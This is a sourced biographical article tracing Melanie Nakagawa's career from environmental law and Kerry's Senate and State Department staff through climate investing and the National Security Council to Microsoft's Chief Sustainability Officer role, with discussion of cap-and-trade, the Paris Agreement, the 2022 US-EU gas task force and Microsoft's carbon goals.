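# Melanie Nakagawa: career from climate diplomacy to Microsoft Chief Sustainability Officer

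## Environmental law, the Senate and the State Department, 2005 to 2017

Melanie Nakagawa is an American lawyer who has been Microsoft's Chief Sustainability Officer since January 2023. She leads the company's environmental strategy and speaks publicly about it on the company's behalf. She previously worked on climate and energy policy in the US Senate, the State Department and the White House, and spent nearly four years between government jobs at Princeville Capital, an investment firm. For most of her government service before 2017, she worked under John Kerry, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee from 2009 and became Secretary of State in February 2013.

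| Dates | Post | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 to 2005 | Co-editor-in-chief of a student law journal, American University | Month she began |
| After 2005 | Attorney, Natural Resources Defense Council | Both dates |
| Between 2009 and 2013 | Energy and environment counsel, Senate Foreign Relations Committee | Both dates |
| 2013 or 2014 to about 2016 | Policy Planning Staff, State Department | Both dates |
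| About 2016 to January 2017 | Deputy Assistant Secretary for Energy Transformation, State Department | Month she began |
| 2017 to January 2021 | Director of climate strategy, Princeville Capital | Month she began |
| January 2021 to about the end of 2022 | Senior Director for Climate and Energy, National Security Council | Month she left |
| January 2023 onward | Chief Sustainability Officer, Microsoft | |

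Her official biographies list her posts without dates, so several rows are estimates. The earliest and latest possible dates for the Senate and Policy Planning jobs come from Kerry's career. Her start date at Princeville is counted back from January 2021, when the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported her appointment to the National Security Council. Data Center Dynamics, in *Microsoft names White House staffer Melanie Nakagawa as chief sustainability officer*, said she had spent nearly four years at the firm.

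### Law school and the Natural Resources Defense Council

Nakagawa studied at Brown University, then earned a law degree in 2005 and a master's in international affairs, both at American University in Washington, D.C. At the law school she edited what is now the Sustainable Development Law & Policy Brief, a student-run journal on conservation, environmental justice and economic development. In *Advancing Climate Solutions Across Sectors*, a 2026 interview by American University Washington College of Law, she called the journal "a chance to build something" and credited three professors, Durwood Zaelke, David Hunter and Ken Markowitz, with opening their networks to the students. She built up the journal but did not found it, as it was already in its fourth volume in summer 2004, when Nakagawa and Herbertson (2004) introduced an issue as joint editors in *Editor's Note*. By fall 2005 Kelly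 Rain was signing the editors' note in her place.

That summer issue dealt with prior informed consent, the principle that people affected by a project must understand it and be free to refuse it. In their *Editors' Note* (2004), Nakagawa and Herbertson asked, among other things, what percentage of a community has to agree before its consent counts. The spring 2005 issue covered business and climate change. The vLex contents list, *No. V-2, May 2005* (2005), includes articles on insurers, an early carbon fund and the carbon market's collapse in one South African community. Nakagawa was therefore editing work on carbon markets some years before she helped write legislation to create one.

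Nakagawa's own article from the period, *The Millennium Challenge Account*, appeared in the fall 2005 issue and examined a foreign aid fund that President George W. Bush had announced in 2002. The fund gives grants to poor countries that already govern well. A new government corporation, whose staff Congress capped at two hundred, ranks candidates on sixteen indicators grouped under just rule, economic freedom and investment in people. A country must beat the median on at least half the indicators in each group. It then designs its own program and signs a "compact" with the corporation. Nakagawa thought the fund's main merits were its small bureaucracy, measurable benchmarks and freedom from earmarks, which Congress uses to steer aid money to politically popular projects.

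Her main objection concerns the median. If five countries score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, the median is 30 and the country with 20 fails. If every country then gains 20 points, that country reaches 40, which is above the old median, but the new median is 50 and it fails again. Nakagawa concluded that the rule could permanently exclude some countries. As she noted, this holds only while countries improve at similar rates. A country that reforms faster than its peers can pass.

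Her other worry applied regardless of that condition. If the fund took the best performers, roughly the top fifth by her account, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and other donors would be left with the hardest cases, and their results would look worse to the Congress that funds them. She thought USAID might end up preparing countries for a fund it did not run, and pointed to $40 million it had already set aside to help seven countries qualify. But only five countries had signed compacts by then, and she presented all of this as a risk to watch.

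After graduating from law school in 2005, Nakagawa worked as an attorney at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that litigates and lobbies. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, and New Energy Events, in *Melanie Nakagawa*, both list her jobs in reverse chronological order and place the Council before the Senate in her career. The dates fit that order, because Kerry became committee chair in 2009 and she followed him from the Senate to the State Department, so she could only have worked at the Council before joining the Senate. Wikipedia's article, in the copy on Kris Yotam's wiki, *Melanie Nakagawa*, doesn't mention the Council and starts her career at the Senate, which is probably an omission. Her work at the Council is much less clear, since the biographies give a job title but no cases or campaigns.

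### Counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee

The Foreign Relations Committee considers treaties, foreign policy bills and diplomatic nominations before the full Senate votes on them, and its counsel do much of the preparation. Margaret Taylor, a later and more senior lawyer there, listed her duties in a résumé published by Brookings, *Margaret L. Taylor* (2018). She wrote and negotiated bills, managed the monthly business meetings for her party, ran oversight of the executive branch and handled the vetting of nominees. Staff also observe events abroad for senators. The committee's senior Republican sent two aides to the United Nations climate talks in Copenhagen in December 2009, and the committee printed their report (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2010).

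Nakagawa covered energy and the environment for Kerry. According to Wikipedia, she reviewed energy security and climate change issues, developed policy recommendations and drafted legislation, but the article does not identify the specific recommendations or legislation. In April 2009 the committee held a hearing, *Global Climate Change* (2009), on American leadership for a new international agreement.

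### The cap-and-trade bill

In the 2026 interview, Nakagawa singled out her Senate work on cap-and-trade legislation as a pivotal moment. She did not name the bill, but it was probably one of Kerry's, since she worked for him. Kerry spent 2009 and 2010 trying to pass a climate law, first with the Democrat Barbara Boxer and then, as Coral Davenport recounted in The New York Times' *Kerry Quietly Makes Priority of Climate Pact*, with the Republican Lindsey Graham and the independent Joseph Lieberman. The second effort produced the American Power Act of May 2010. Nakagawa may have worked on either bill or both.

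Cap-and-trade limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits to emit within the limit. Suppose two power plants each emit 100 tons of carbon dioxide, and the government wants to cut the total from 200 tons to 160. It gives each plant 80 permits, one per ton. The first plant can cut its emissions for $10 a ton, and the second for $50. If each cut 20 tons, they would spend $1,200 in total. With trading, the first plant cuts 40 tons for $400 and sells its 20 spare permits to the second for, say, $30 each. Both plants save money, and total emissions still fall to 160 tons. The government then lowers the number of permits each year.

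The American Power Act aimed to cut emissions to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020. It set a floor and a ceiling for the permit price, initially $12 and $25 a ton, so that companies could plan. It also let them meet part of their obligation with emission cuts made abroad, including cuts from protecting forests. A Foreign Relations counsel would most naturally have been useful on provisions of that kind, but there is no documentation of which clauses, if any, Nakagawa drafted.

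The bill failed because it lacked votes in the Senate, where most contested legislation needs 60 of 100 senators to end debate. President Barack Obama told the Copenhagen conference in December 2009 that the Senate would soon pass the measure. Graham, the only Republican sponsor, withdrew in April 2010 in a dispute over whether the Senate would take up immigration first. Kerry and Lieberman published the text without him, and in July the Democratic leadership gave up on bringing it to a vote.

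Nakagawa says she learned that "climate policy touches everything" and that climate and energy cannot be handled as separate issues. The two are closely linked, since a limit on carbon dioxide is in practice a rule about electricity, fuel and manufacturing. But this does little to explain the defeat, because Kerry's bill did combine them, with support for nuclear power and offshore drilling included to win over doubtful senators, and it still failed. The interview took place some sixteen years later, so it is better evidence of how she came to see her career than of what she thought in 2010.

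### Kerry's Policy Planning Staff

After losing in Congress, Kerry tried to get results without it at the State Department. Soon after taking office in 2013, he ordered that every meeting between senior American diplomats and top foreign officials include a discussion of climate change. In Davenport's account, he also put climate specialists, whom Davenport did not name, on his personal staff. Nakagawa joined the Policy Planning Staff, which advises the Secretary of State on longer-term strategy, and by May 2014 she was speaking for it in public.

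On March 7, 2014, Kerry issued his first Policy Guidance, an instruction to the whole department, and devoted it to climate change. *Kerry urges US envoys to make climate change a priority* (AFP, 2014) reported that it went to 70,000 staff and 275 embassies. In the accompanying message, *We Need To Elevate the Environment in Everything We Do* (2014), Kerry told ambassadors to treat the issue as a priority and every bureau to take it up in its daily work. Much of the guidance was conventional climate diplomacy, such as work with more than 50 partner countries, money for clean energy and fewer subsidies for fossil fuels. The last of its seven points, quoted in The Center for Climate & Security's *State Department Policy Directive* (2014), was unusual because it asked officials to build climate into work on women's empowerment, urbanization, conflict and national security, and into the department's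 own management.

Nakagawa said in a 2026 interview that she had helped develop guidance linking climate to subjects from national security to human rights. Her description closely fits the March 2014 document, although human rights do not appear in that last point, and she may also have had a companion paper in mind. Her own later account is the only evidence that she helped draft the guidance. Her role in explaining and promoting the policy is much better documented, because people wrote down what she said at the time.

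They did so at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, in May 2014. The event was about REDD+, a United Nations program that aims to reduce greenhouse gas emissions by paying to keep forests standing. The institute's summary, *Raising the Bar for REDD+*, dates the event to May 18, while *Melanie Nakagawa on Integrating Gender Into REDD+ at the Department of State* (Borenstein, 2014) dates her talk to May 16. May 18 was a Sunday, so May 16 is more likely.

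Nakagawa described a departmental "road map" that listed gender as one of three core areas for staff to connect with climate. She argued that women in developing countries suffer disproportionately from extreme weather because they start with less money and less political power. She added that they are also "change agents" who use new technology in their communities, so a climate program that ignores them is less effective. Her example was wPower, a partnership intended to equip 8,000 women in East Africa, Nigeria and India to sell clean energy to 3.5 million people over three years. She suggested that it would achieve more alongside payments for protecting forests. She also wanted the department to publish its mapping data so that farmers could raise yields on their existing land and have less reason to clear more.

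Nakagawa described Hariyo Ban, a USAID forest project she had visited in Nepal. Villagers told her that women had held about 30 percent of the seats on community forestry committees but had no real say until USAID trained the members in governance and gender equality. Women now held more than half the seats. Another speaker, Shikha Shrestha of the aid group CARE Nepal, had worked on the project and described a similar rise in women's membership. According to the Wilson Center's account, a Nepalese government rule that each group have a woman as chair or secretary also contributed, so the training was probably one of several causes.

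Nakagawa then told the audience about a Republican senator who had visited the Brazilian rainforest a few years earlier and then became a close collaborator on a forestry bill. The summary names neither the senator nor the bill, but the story gives a little evidence about her Senate years and shows her turning to the kind of persuasion that Kerry's climate bill had lacked.

### The making of the Paris Agreement

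The larger goal behind the guidance was a global climate treaty in 2015. Kerry raised the subject again that April in the department's four-year planning review, which made climate one of four strategic priorities, alongside terrorism, economic growth and democracy (King, *US State dept labels climate change "strategic priority"*). A State Department document from March 2015, held by the National Security Archive (2015), describes a draft negotiating text that compiled every country's proposals and in which "not one word is agreed".

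American negotiators wanted China and other large emitters to take on obligations, but they wanted no binding cuts for the United States. Bunk's *The Paris Climate Agreement at 10 Years*, drawing on the declassified papers, describes a proposal from New Zealand that offered a way to reconcile these conflicting aims. Each country would be legally required to submit an emissions target, but not to meet it.

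The agreement was designed this way because of the Senate. A treaty with binding targets would have needed the consent of two-thirds of the senators (Bunk's text says 60 votes, but that is the number needed to end debate on a bill). Kerry had not found even 60 in 2010. If the targets were not binding, the president could join through an executive agreement, on his own authority. A later president could leave just as easily, and the United States did leave before rejoining in 2021. Not all other governments were happy with the arrangement, and one American strategy paper described trouble controlling the European Union's expectations about legal force. Countries still adopted the Paris Agreement with this approach in December 2015. In September 2016 Obama handed the American documents to the United Nations Secretary-General, as pictured in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Record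 Begins to Detail U.S. Negotiating Strategy in Paris Agreement* (2025).

The Stimson Center's biography of Nakagawa credits her with "spearheading" efforts to elevate climate as a foreign policy priority and to reach the 2015 agreement. The first claim fits the record of 2014, but the second needs qualification because the negotiations belonged to a different office, that of the Special Envoy for Climate Change, Todd Stern. The envoy briefed American embassies on the state of the talks in a May 2015 cable from the U.S. Department of State. Nakagawa made the same distinction at the Wilson Center, when she asked how everybody in the department, "not just our climate negotiators", could take part. This evidence suggests that her job was to advise Kerry and bring the rest of the department behind the effort, not to negotiate the text, though her work may well have mattered to the outcome.

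### Deputy Assistant Secretary for Energy Transformation

After the agreement was signed, governments had to carry out their promises, which for most of them meant changing how they produced energy. Nakagawa worked on this problem in her last post under Obama. She was a deputy assistant secretary, the senior official in charge of the Energy Transformation division of the Bureau of Energy Resources, the State Department's office for energy diplomacy. According to Wikipedia, she held the post in the administration's final year, which implies that she started in about January 2016.

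Amos Hochstein led the bureau. His biography, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amos J Hochstein* (2016), describes work linking energy and national security: advice to the Secretary on global energy supplies, and a strategy for bringing renewable power into energy systems around the world. Nakagawa's role, according to the Stimson Center, was to support countries "implementing clean energy commitments" and help them adopt low-carbon technologies. One of the division's later programs, Asia EDGE, can illustrate this kind of support, although it began after Nakagawa had left. Singapore International Energy Week's *Katy Clarke* describes an adviser in the division who led the program, a $50 million American initiative on energy security in the Indo-Pacific.

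There is no source comparable to the Wilson Center talk for her own months in the post. The biographies don't name any country she advised or project she started, and a year is short for work of this kind. The job moved her from arguing that climate belonged in foreign policy to the practical question of how countries would get and pay for cleaner technology. When the administration ended in January 2017, she took up that question as an investor.

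## Climate investing and the White House, 2017 to 2022

### Princeville Capital's climate fund

In 2019, Nakagawa explained her move into finance on CleanCapital's *Experts Only Podcast #54 With Climate Impact Investing Expert, Melanie Nakagawa*. In her last State Department job, which involved countries such as India and Morocco, she had learned how little public money there was for clean energy compared with what the transition would cost. She didn't expect the new Trump administration to add any. Private investors had far more, and she thought that by 2016 or 2017 they could earn good returns on climate technology.

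Princeville Capital, which has offices in San Francisco, Hong Kong and Amsterdam, buys stakes in fast-growing technology companies. When it hired Nakagawa, it ran one fund, Princeville Global, for software and internet companies, and its partners were planning a second for climate technology. By Nakagawa's account, they knew technology and capital markets but lacked climate expertise, so they hired her to work on policy and regulation from Washington. She looked for markets with what she called a "policy pull", where rules or targets already give customers a reason to buy. For instance, utilities in a state that wants all its electricity to come from clean sources have a reason to buy software that balances wind and solar power. In a 2019 interview with VentureWell, a nonprofit that supports inventors, she named California, New Mexico and New Jersey as states with such policies.

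Her later official biographies credit her with launching the fund, which slightly overstates her role. She told CleanCapital that the partners brought her in as they were starting it. She led the firm's climate strategy, but the firm named its three managing partners, Emmanuel DeSousa, Eric Kosmowski and Joaquin Rodriguez Torres, as the team's leaders.

The fund did growth-stage investing, buying stakes in companies that already had a product and revenue and needed money to expand. Such funds pool money from outside investors, sell their stakes some years later and return the proceeds, minus fees. Nakagawa said Princeville invested about $20 million to $50 million in each company and wanted companies that were thinking about an exit, usually a sale or a stock market listing, within three to five years. If a fund paid $30 million for 15 percent of a company, it would triple its money if the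 whole company sold for $600 million four years later, but lose half if the price were $100 million. Because Princeville took minority stakes, it could help managers expand abroad but could not give them orders.

The firm also had to decide what counted as a climate company. Many funds exclude certain industries, such as fossil fuels or tobacco. Princeville added an entry test under the trademark "Climate Positive". Staff scored each candidate on climate measures, mainly emissions and efficiency and sometimes biodiversity, and gave credit for helping people adapt to a warmer climate as well as for cutting emissions. Companies that scored above a threshold went on to a financial review, and those that received money reported their climate results every year.

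A company with a good climate score could still fail the financial review. Nakagawa said the fund would turn down a company with a large climate effect that needed a grant every year to stay profitable. It would prefer a fast-growing company with a smaller effect, because the effect would grow with the company. She called the fund "returns focused first" and said it almost avoided the label of impact fund. This approach makes sense for a firm trying to draw ordinary investors into the sector, but it rules out technologies that lose money for years before they work. The firm also judged its own investments, using a scorecard and threshold it had set itself.

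### DiCaprio, and the size of the fund

In March 2019 the actor Leonardo DiCaprio joined the fund as an adviser and investor. Nakagawa had crossed paths with him at the Paris climate talks, where Kerry filmed a scene for one of his documentaries. *Leonardo DiCaprio Has a New Job* (Chasan, 2019) and the South China Morning Post's *Leonardo DiCaprio takes on new role* both put the fund's assets at about $150 million. In November, Princeville Capital announced that the fund had closed above its target and would invest more than $300 million. Axios reported that it would do so over four years.

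The two figures probably describe the same fund at different points in its fundraising. Such funds collect commitments in stages and "close" when they stop taking new investors, so $150 million would be the amount Princeville had raised by March. The firm's total assets rose from $500 million to over $750 million in the same months, which fits this explanation.

$300 million is enough for stakes in six to fifteen companies at $20 million to $50 million each. The closing announcement listed smart grids, efficiency in industry and buildings, precision agriculture, smart cities and climate resilience as sectors, but named no companies. Nakagawa's examples in the VentureWell interview were also types of technology, such as drones that show farmers which parts of a field need water and apps that report indoor air quality. It is therefore unclear which investments, if any, she helped choose.

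Axios contrasted the fund with Breakthrough Energy Ventures, led by Bill Gates, which often backs startups with longer horizons. A fund that hopes to sell its stake within five years cannot wait for a laboratory that may need ten years and several failed attempts before it sells a new kind of cement, but it can back a company whose irrigation software is already on sale and can save water and energy this season. Nakagawa described Princeville to VentureWell as a "follow-on" investor for technologies that had left the lab. Its approach could cut emissions sooner, but it relied on technology that governments or more patient investors had already paid to develop.

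While at Princeville, Nakagawa was also a non-resident fellow at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, according to her Stimson Center biography. The biography gives no dates for the fellowship and mentions no research.

### The climate post at the National Security Council

Nakagawa worked on climate and energy for Joe Biden's transition team before returning to government as his Senior Director for Climate and Energy at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and security policy for the president. Biden-Harris Transition's *President-elect Joe Biden and Vice President-elect Kamala Harris Announce Additional Members* (2021) announced the appointment on January 8, 2021. She also held the rank of Special Assistant to the President.

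The council consists of the president, the vice president and several cabinet secretaries. Its staff, who answered in these years to the National Security Advisor, Jake Sullivan, do most of the daily work. Staff members chair the committees in their own subjects where departments settle their differences (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Biden largely kept this system in *National Security Memorandum 2*, according to Bellinger (2021). A senior director can therefore call departments to a meeting, set the agenda and shape the advice to the president, but the president makes the decisions and the departments control the money and the programs.

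According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022), most of these posts need no Senate confirmation, and Congress does not routinely hear testimony from the people who hold them. The job is therefore quick to fill, but the work is harder to document than that of an assistant secretary of state, who testifies at hearings. The record of Nakagawa's time in the job consists of a few meeting records and talks.

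In February 2021, Biden ordered a government report on climate change and migration, with a 180-day deadline (DeCesaro, 2026). Jennifer DeCesaro, whom the Center for Climate & Security (2021) identified as the NSC's director for climate security and resilience, later reviewed the work in *Lessons Learned from the Biden Administration’s Initial Efforts on Climate Migration*. By her account, NSC staff brought together the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, USAID and the intelligence agencies, some of which doubted that the subject deserved their time. The staff divided the drafting among four groups, held weekly meetings and kept the final say over the text.

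The report came out that October, alongside the first climate assessment on which all 18 members of the US intelligence community had agreed (Axios, *White House unveils landmark reports on climate links to security, migration*, 2021). The report's only recommendation was a permanent policy process on climate migration within the NSC. The administration gave the task to a working group that had no power to make decisions, and the agencies put less effort into it. The staff had gotten reluctant departments to produce a text but could not make them act on it. DeCesaro's account describes the staff as a group, so Nakagawa's own contribution is unclear.

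*Tackling the Climate Crisis at Home and Abroad* (Federal Register, 2021), Biden's order of January 27, created the post of special envoy for climate, which went to Kerry, and a White House office for domestic climate policy, which Gina McCarthy led. The National Security Council, where Nakagawa worked, was responsible for tying climate to foreign and security policy. The order required every agency with extensive international work to write a climate strategy within 90 days and send it to the president through the National Security Advisor. Kerry had asked one department for something similar in his 2014 guidance. He now sat on the council, and AIP reported that he was expected to draw on its staff, so Nakagawa was again working alongside her former boss.

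### The return to the Paris Agreement

Biden moved to rejoin the Paris Agreement on January 20, 2021, his first day in office, and the United States became a party again 30 days later. A 2021 biography of Nakagawa published by Le Cercle des économistes, a French association of economists, lists rejoining the agreement among her work.

Biden had promised during his campaign to rejoin the Paris Agreement, and doing so took little more than his signature because it needed no Senate vote. Nakagawa more plausibly contributed before and after the day he signed. DeCesaro recalled that the transition team, on which Nakagawa handled climate, drafted the executive orders that set Biden's priorities.

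As a party to the Paris Agreement again, the United States needed a new emissions target. In his order, Biden told officials to start on it immediately and aim to finish before a summit of world leaders he would host. They also had 90 days to write a plan for helping poorer countries pay for emission cuts, which also went to the president partly through the National Security Advisor. In April 2021 the administration pledged to cut emissions to 50 to 52 percent below their 2005 level by 2030. Nakagawa's office would normally have coordinated both documents, but there is no public account of what she did on either.

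Biden's January 2021 order lasted until January 20, 2025, when Trump revoked it, as recorded in FedCenter's *Executive Order 14008* (2021).

### Gas for Europe after the invasion of Ukraine

By 2022 Nakagawa's official biography, as printed by New Energy Events, no longer mentioned the Paris Agreement and described her task as bringing "climate change and energy security" into foreign policy. The new wording matches events in Europe, where Russia, the source of more than a third of the European Union's imported gas, invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022.

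The United States and the European Commission had anticipated the danger. Four weeks before the invasion, the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President von der Leyen* (2022) committed the Commission to work on the security of gas supplies in ways compatible with reaching net-zero emissions. On March 25 the two set up a joint task force. The White House's *Joint Statement between the United States and the European Commission* (2022) sets out its terms. The United States would try to find Europe at least 15 billion cubic meters of additional liquefied natural gas (LNG) that year. LNG is gas cooled into a liquid so that ships can carry it where no pipeline runs. The Commission would work to ensure European demand for about 50 billion cubic meters a year of additional American LNG until at least 2030.

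According to the White House's *Readout of U.S.-EU Task Force on European Energy Security Meeting* (2022), the task force met by video on June 22 "under the leadership of" Nakagawa and Ditte Juul Jørgensen, the European Commission's director general for energy. They served under two co-chairs, Björn Seibert for the Commission and Amos Hochstein for the White House, which made Nakagawa the second-ranking American on the task force. Hochstein had run the State Department bureau where Nakagawa worked in 2016. The meeting covered new sources of gas and ways to use less.

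Five days later, Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, reported on progress in the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Ursula von der Leyen*. American LNG exports to Europe since March had nearly tripled compared with 2021. The task force had also met companies about heat pumps and smart thermostats and set a first goal of installing 1.5 million thermostats in European homes that year.

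The United States delivered 56 billion cubic meters of LNG to the EU in 2022, according to *EU-US Energy Council Sets Goals*, a report in the trade newsletter WTTL on a later EU-US meeting. Russia's share of the EU's gas imports fell from 37 percent to 16 percent. The newsletter describes the 56 billion as double the American target, but the target was 15 billion in additional gas and 56 billion is the total. The claim is therefore correct only if the United States delivered no more than about 26 billion the year before.

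The task force's contribution is harder to determine. An export terminal takes years to build, so most of the increase by June must have come from shipments that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Many of these would probably have gone to Europe without the task force, because private companies sell American LNG and European buyers were paying very high prices. The task force's measures on permits, long-term contracts and demand were more likely to matter in later years.

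### The Meridian briefing

Nakagawa presented her views to about 30 people on May 12, 2022, at the Meridian International Center, a Washington organization that brings diplomats and companies together. The surviving record is the center's list of takeaways, *Meridian Global Business Briefing with Melanie Nakagawa*, which often does not distinguish her opinions from background and administration policy.

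She argued for a broader definition of national security that included climate and energy. She also wanted the United States to work with its partners on rules for new technologies, including the clean energy technologies needed to cut emissions. The summary singles out the Quad, a partnership of the United States, Australia, India and Japan, for its commitment to low-emission technology. All four governments also worry about China's power, which may be one reason an NSC official would choose the Quad as an example, although the summary does not mention China.

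The First Movers Coalition, another of the initiatives covered, began at the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow in 2021. Its members are companies that commit to buying zero-emission goods and services by 2030. These commitments are meant to create demand for products such as low-carbon steel, which few customers order because it costs more than ordinary steel. Without orders, nobody builds the large plants that would bring the price down. A steelmaker can show a bank its customers' commitments when seeking money to build. This resembles the policy pull that Nakagawa had looked for at Princeville, but it comes from corporate customers. In 2019 she had already named corporate commitments as one of the two trends that excited her most. The coalition's value depends on whether its members make the purchases they have pledged.

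She expected the next climate conference, in Egypt that November, to focus on carrying out promises already made. Countries had agreed in Glasgow to report their progress every year instead of every five years, and she believed this would hold governments to account.

Gas had become expensive, and government forecasters expected Americans to burn 4 percent more coal that year. Nakagawa saw this as a growing concern, and according to the summary, the administration concluded that the country needed more gas infrastructure, built with net zero in mind. The summary mentions only one harm from coal, acid rain. The usual climate argument for gas over coal is that a coal plant emits roughly twice as much carbon dioxide for the same electricity. Nakagawa surely knew this, so the emphasis on acid rain may be the host's.

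### Securing gas while cutting emissions

Gas terminals are hard to build with net zero in mind because they last for decades. Investors will pay for one only if they expect customers for much of that time, so the March statement promised support for long-term contracts. But the EU also planned to use far less gas. The White House's *United States and European Commission Announce Task Force* (2022), a fact sheet from the same day, cites an EU goal of saving 170 billion cubic meters a year by 2030. Both plans could work for a time if American gas replaced Russian gas while total use fell, but after 2030 the terminals would still be there and their owners would still want to use them.

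The administration responded mainly by making lower demand half of the task force's job. The fact sheet cites EU estimates that in 2022, saving energy in homes could replace 15.5 billion cubic meters of gas and building wind and solar power faster could replace another 20 billion. Together, that is more than twice the 15 billion of extra LNG. European gas demand later fell by 19 percent, according to WTTL, although high prices would have caused some of that drop even without a policy.

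The administration also promised that new gas terminals would run on clean power, leak less methane and be ready to carry hydrogen later. The methane promise matters most for the climate, because natural gas is mostly methane, which traps far more heat than carbon dioxide while in the air. Enough leakage can cancel the advantage of gas over coal. In June the two governments said they would work to align their LNG trade with an internationally accepted standard for measuring methane emissions. This was a sensible step, but it did not yet limit leaks.

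The weakest part of the answer was the condition that growth in American LNG be "consistent with our shared net zero goals". The March statement contains no test for this and no date by which a terminal must close or switch to hydrogen. *EU-US Energy Council*, by the climate think tank E3G, argued that Europe had responded to an earlier crisis by finding new routes for gas and now had better options in efficiency and clean energy, which would serve both security and the climate. That is persuasive as a plan for the decade, but it was less help for the winter of 2022, when homes with gas boilers needed gas. The administration had reason to pursue gas supplies as well as efficiency and clean energy.

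### Leaving the White House

Nakagawa left the NSC in August 2022, according to ESG News' *Microsoft Appoints Former Biden Official Melanie Nakagawa as Chief Sustainability Officer*, which cited BizJournals. Bravender and Brugger (2022) support this date in *Meet Biden's climate team 2.0*, writing on September 6 that she and McCarthy had announced their departures shortly after Biden signed his main climate law on August 16. Stephanie Epner, another longtime Kerry aide, was already acting in Nakagawa's post. That November, the White House's *Joint Readout of U.S.-EU Task Force Meeting on Energy Security* (2022) listed Epner in Nakagawa's former place on the task force. Nakagawa started at Microsoft about four months after leaving the NSC.

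## Appointment and responsibilities at Microsoft

On December 15, 2022, Microsoft announced that Nakagawa would join in January 2023 as Chief Sustainability Officer. She would be a corporate vice president and report to Brad Smith, vice chair and president, who reports to chief executive Satya Nadella.

Her predecessor was Lucas Joppa, who joined Microsoft in 2010 as a computational ecologist and became its first Chief Environmental Officer in 2018. The company told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that the two roles would be similar despite the new title. Joppa had a doctorate in ecology and had helped design the company's carbon goals and climate investment fund, while Nakagawa was a lawyer who had worked in policy and finance. Joppa left in September 2022 for Haveli Investments, a new private equity firm. In Bloomberg News' *Microsoft’s Former Sustainability Chief Explains Why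 Private Equity Can Help*, he said he wanted to repeat at many companies what he had done at Microsoft, and that managers can ignore an investor with a tiny stake.

Smith said he chose Nakagawa for her almost two decades of experience where policy, business and technology meet. He also mentioned her part in the energy response to the war in Ukraine. He had just returned from the climate conference in Egypt and wanted Microsoft to move faster. Carrying out existing pledges was a major theme of the conference, as Nakagawa had predicted that May.

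Kerry called her "someone I've trusted for well over a decade on climate and energy". Praise from a former boss is weak evidence of her merits, but the length of time he gave suggests that she joined his Senate staff early in the possible range of 2009 to 2013. Nakagawa said the job would use "all of my professional muscles", referring to diplomacy, helping technology companies grow, and working with communities and nonprofits. She did not mention experience running buildings, supply chains or power systems, where Microsoft's emissions arise.

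### The goals she inherited

Microsoft had set its carbon goals three years earlier (Microsoft, 2020). It promised to be carbon negative by 2030 and, by 2050, to remove as much carbon as it had emitted directly or through its electricity use since its founding in 1975. The same year, it pledged to produce zero waste and become "water positive", which means supplying more clean water than it uses, both by 2030. GeekWire's report on her appointment misstated the carbon goals as neutrality by 2030 and carbon negativity by 2050. Microsoft had called itself carbon neutral since 2012.

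It had done so mainly by paying other people to avoid emissions. If a company emits a ton of carbon dioxide and pays a landowner not to cut down some trees, it can call itself neutral, but the ton it emitted is still in the air. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air, for instance by planting a new forest or by using machines to filter out the gas so it can be stored underground. Microsoft decided that only removal would count toward the new goal.

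The goal covers three categories of emissions. Scope 1 is what a company emits itself, such as the exhaust from a data center's backup generators. Scope 2 comes from producing the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 is everything else linked to its business, from making the steel in a new building to powering a customer's Xbox. Microsoft expected to emit 16 million metric tons in 2020, of which about 100,000 were scope 1, 4 million scope 2 and 12 million scope 3.

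Microsoft planned to bring its scope 1 and 2 emissions close to zero and cut scope 3 by more than half. If it did so and emitted 6 million tons in 2030, it would need to remove more than 6 million tons that year to be carbon negative. It could in principle reach the goal without any cuts, while still emitting 16 million tons, but it would have to find more than 16 million tons of removal to buy. In fiscal 2021 it contracted for 1.4 million tons, which it described as the largest such purchase in the world, and some of that removal might never happen if a project failed.

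The 2050 promise covers only emissions Microsoft produces "directly or through its use of electricity", which are scopes 1 and 2. It leaves out scope 3, which made up about three-quarters of the 2020 estimate.

### The rise in emissions before she arrived

Microsoft's emissions rose 21 percent in the fiscal year that ended in June 2021, from 11.6 million tons to 14.1 million, according to its *2021 Environmental Sustainability Report*. Emissions from capital goods, which include new buildings and servers, grew the most, by 1.2 million tons, or about half the net rise. Microsoft attributed the growth mainly to its cloud business, along with higher sales and use of devices such as the Xbox during the pandemic.

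The starting figure of 11.6 million tons is well below the 16 million Microsoft had expected for 2020, mostly because of how it counted electricity. The 4 million tons of scope 2 in the original estimate match what the local power grids emitted to supply Microsoft. The later total includes credit for the renewable power the company buys, which reduces scope 2 to about 0.2 million tons. Scopes 1 and 2 together fell 17 percent in 2021 with this credit, but scope 2 rose 16 percent without it. The report printed both versions, but its foreword mentioned only the fall.

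Microsoft's *On the road to 2030* reports that total emissions fell 0.5 percent the next year, 2022, and that scope 3 emissions, the hardest for a company to control, made up more than 96 percent of what remained. Nakagawa therefore took over a footprint that had stopped growing for the moment.

### Three missions and limited authority

Smith gave her three missions: to move Microsoft toward its 2030 goals, to help customers reach theirs with Microsoft's technology, and to work with governments, nonprofits and other businesses on the wider conditions for progress, including climate laws, common rules for carbon accounting, job training and new markets for climate technology. The third mission was the closest to her earlier work.

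She depended on colleagues for all of this. Her operations staff would work with Finance and with specialists in other divisions on the company's footprint, and other executives already led product development, marketing and sales. Smith wrote that success "requires navigating a matrix rather than managing a system of command and control". In a matrix, employees answer to their own division but also work with teams that span all of them. Nakagawa's team was to bring the divisions together and speak publicly for the company.

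This implies that Nakagawa could not decide how many data centers Microsoft built, and the announcement did not give her a veto over any of them. She could argue for cleaner steel or a different site. She could also use a system set up in Joppa's time, in which each division had its own environmental targets, senior leaders reviewed progress twice a year, and part of executives' incentive pay depended on carbon reductions.

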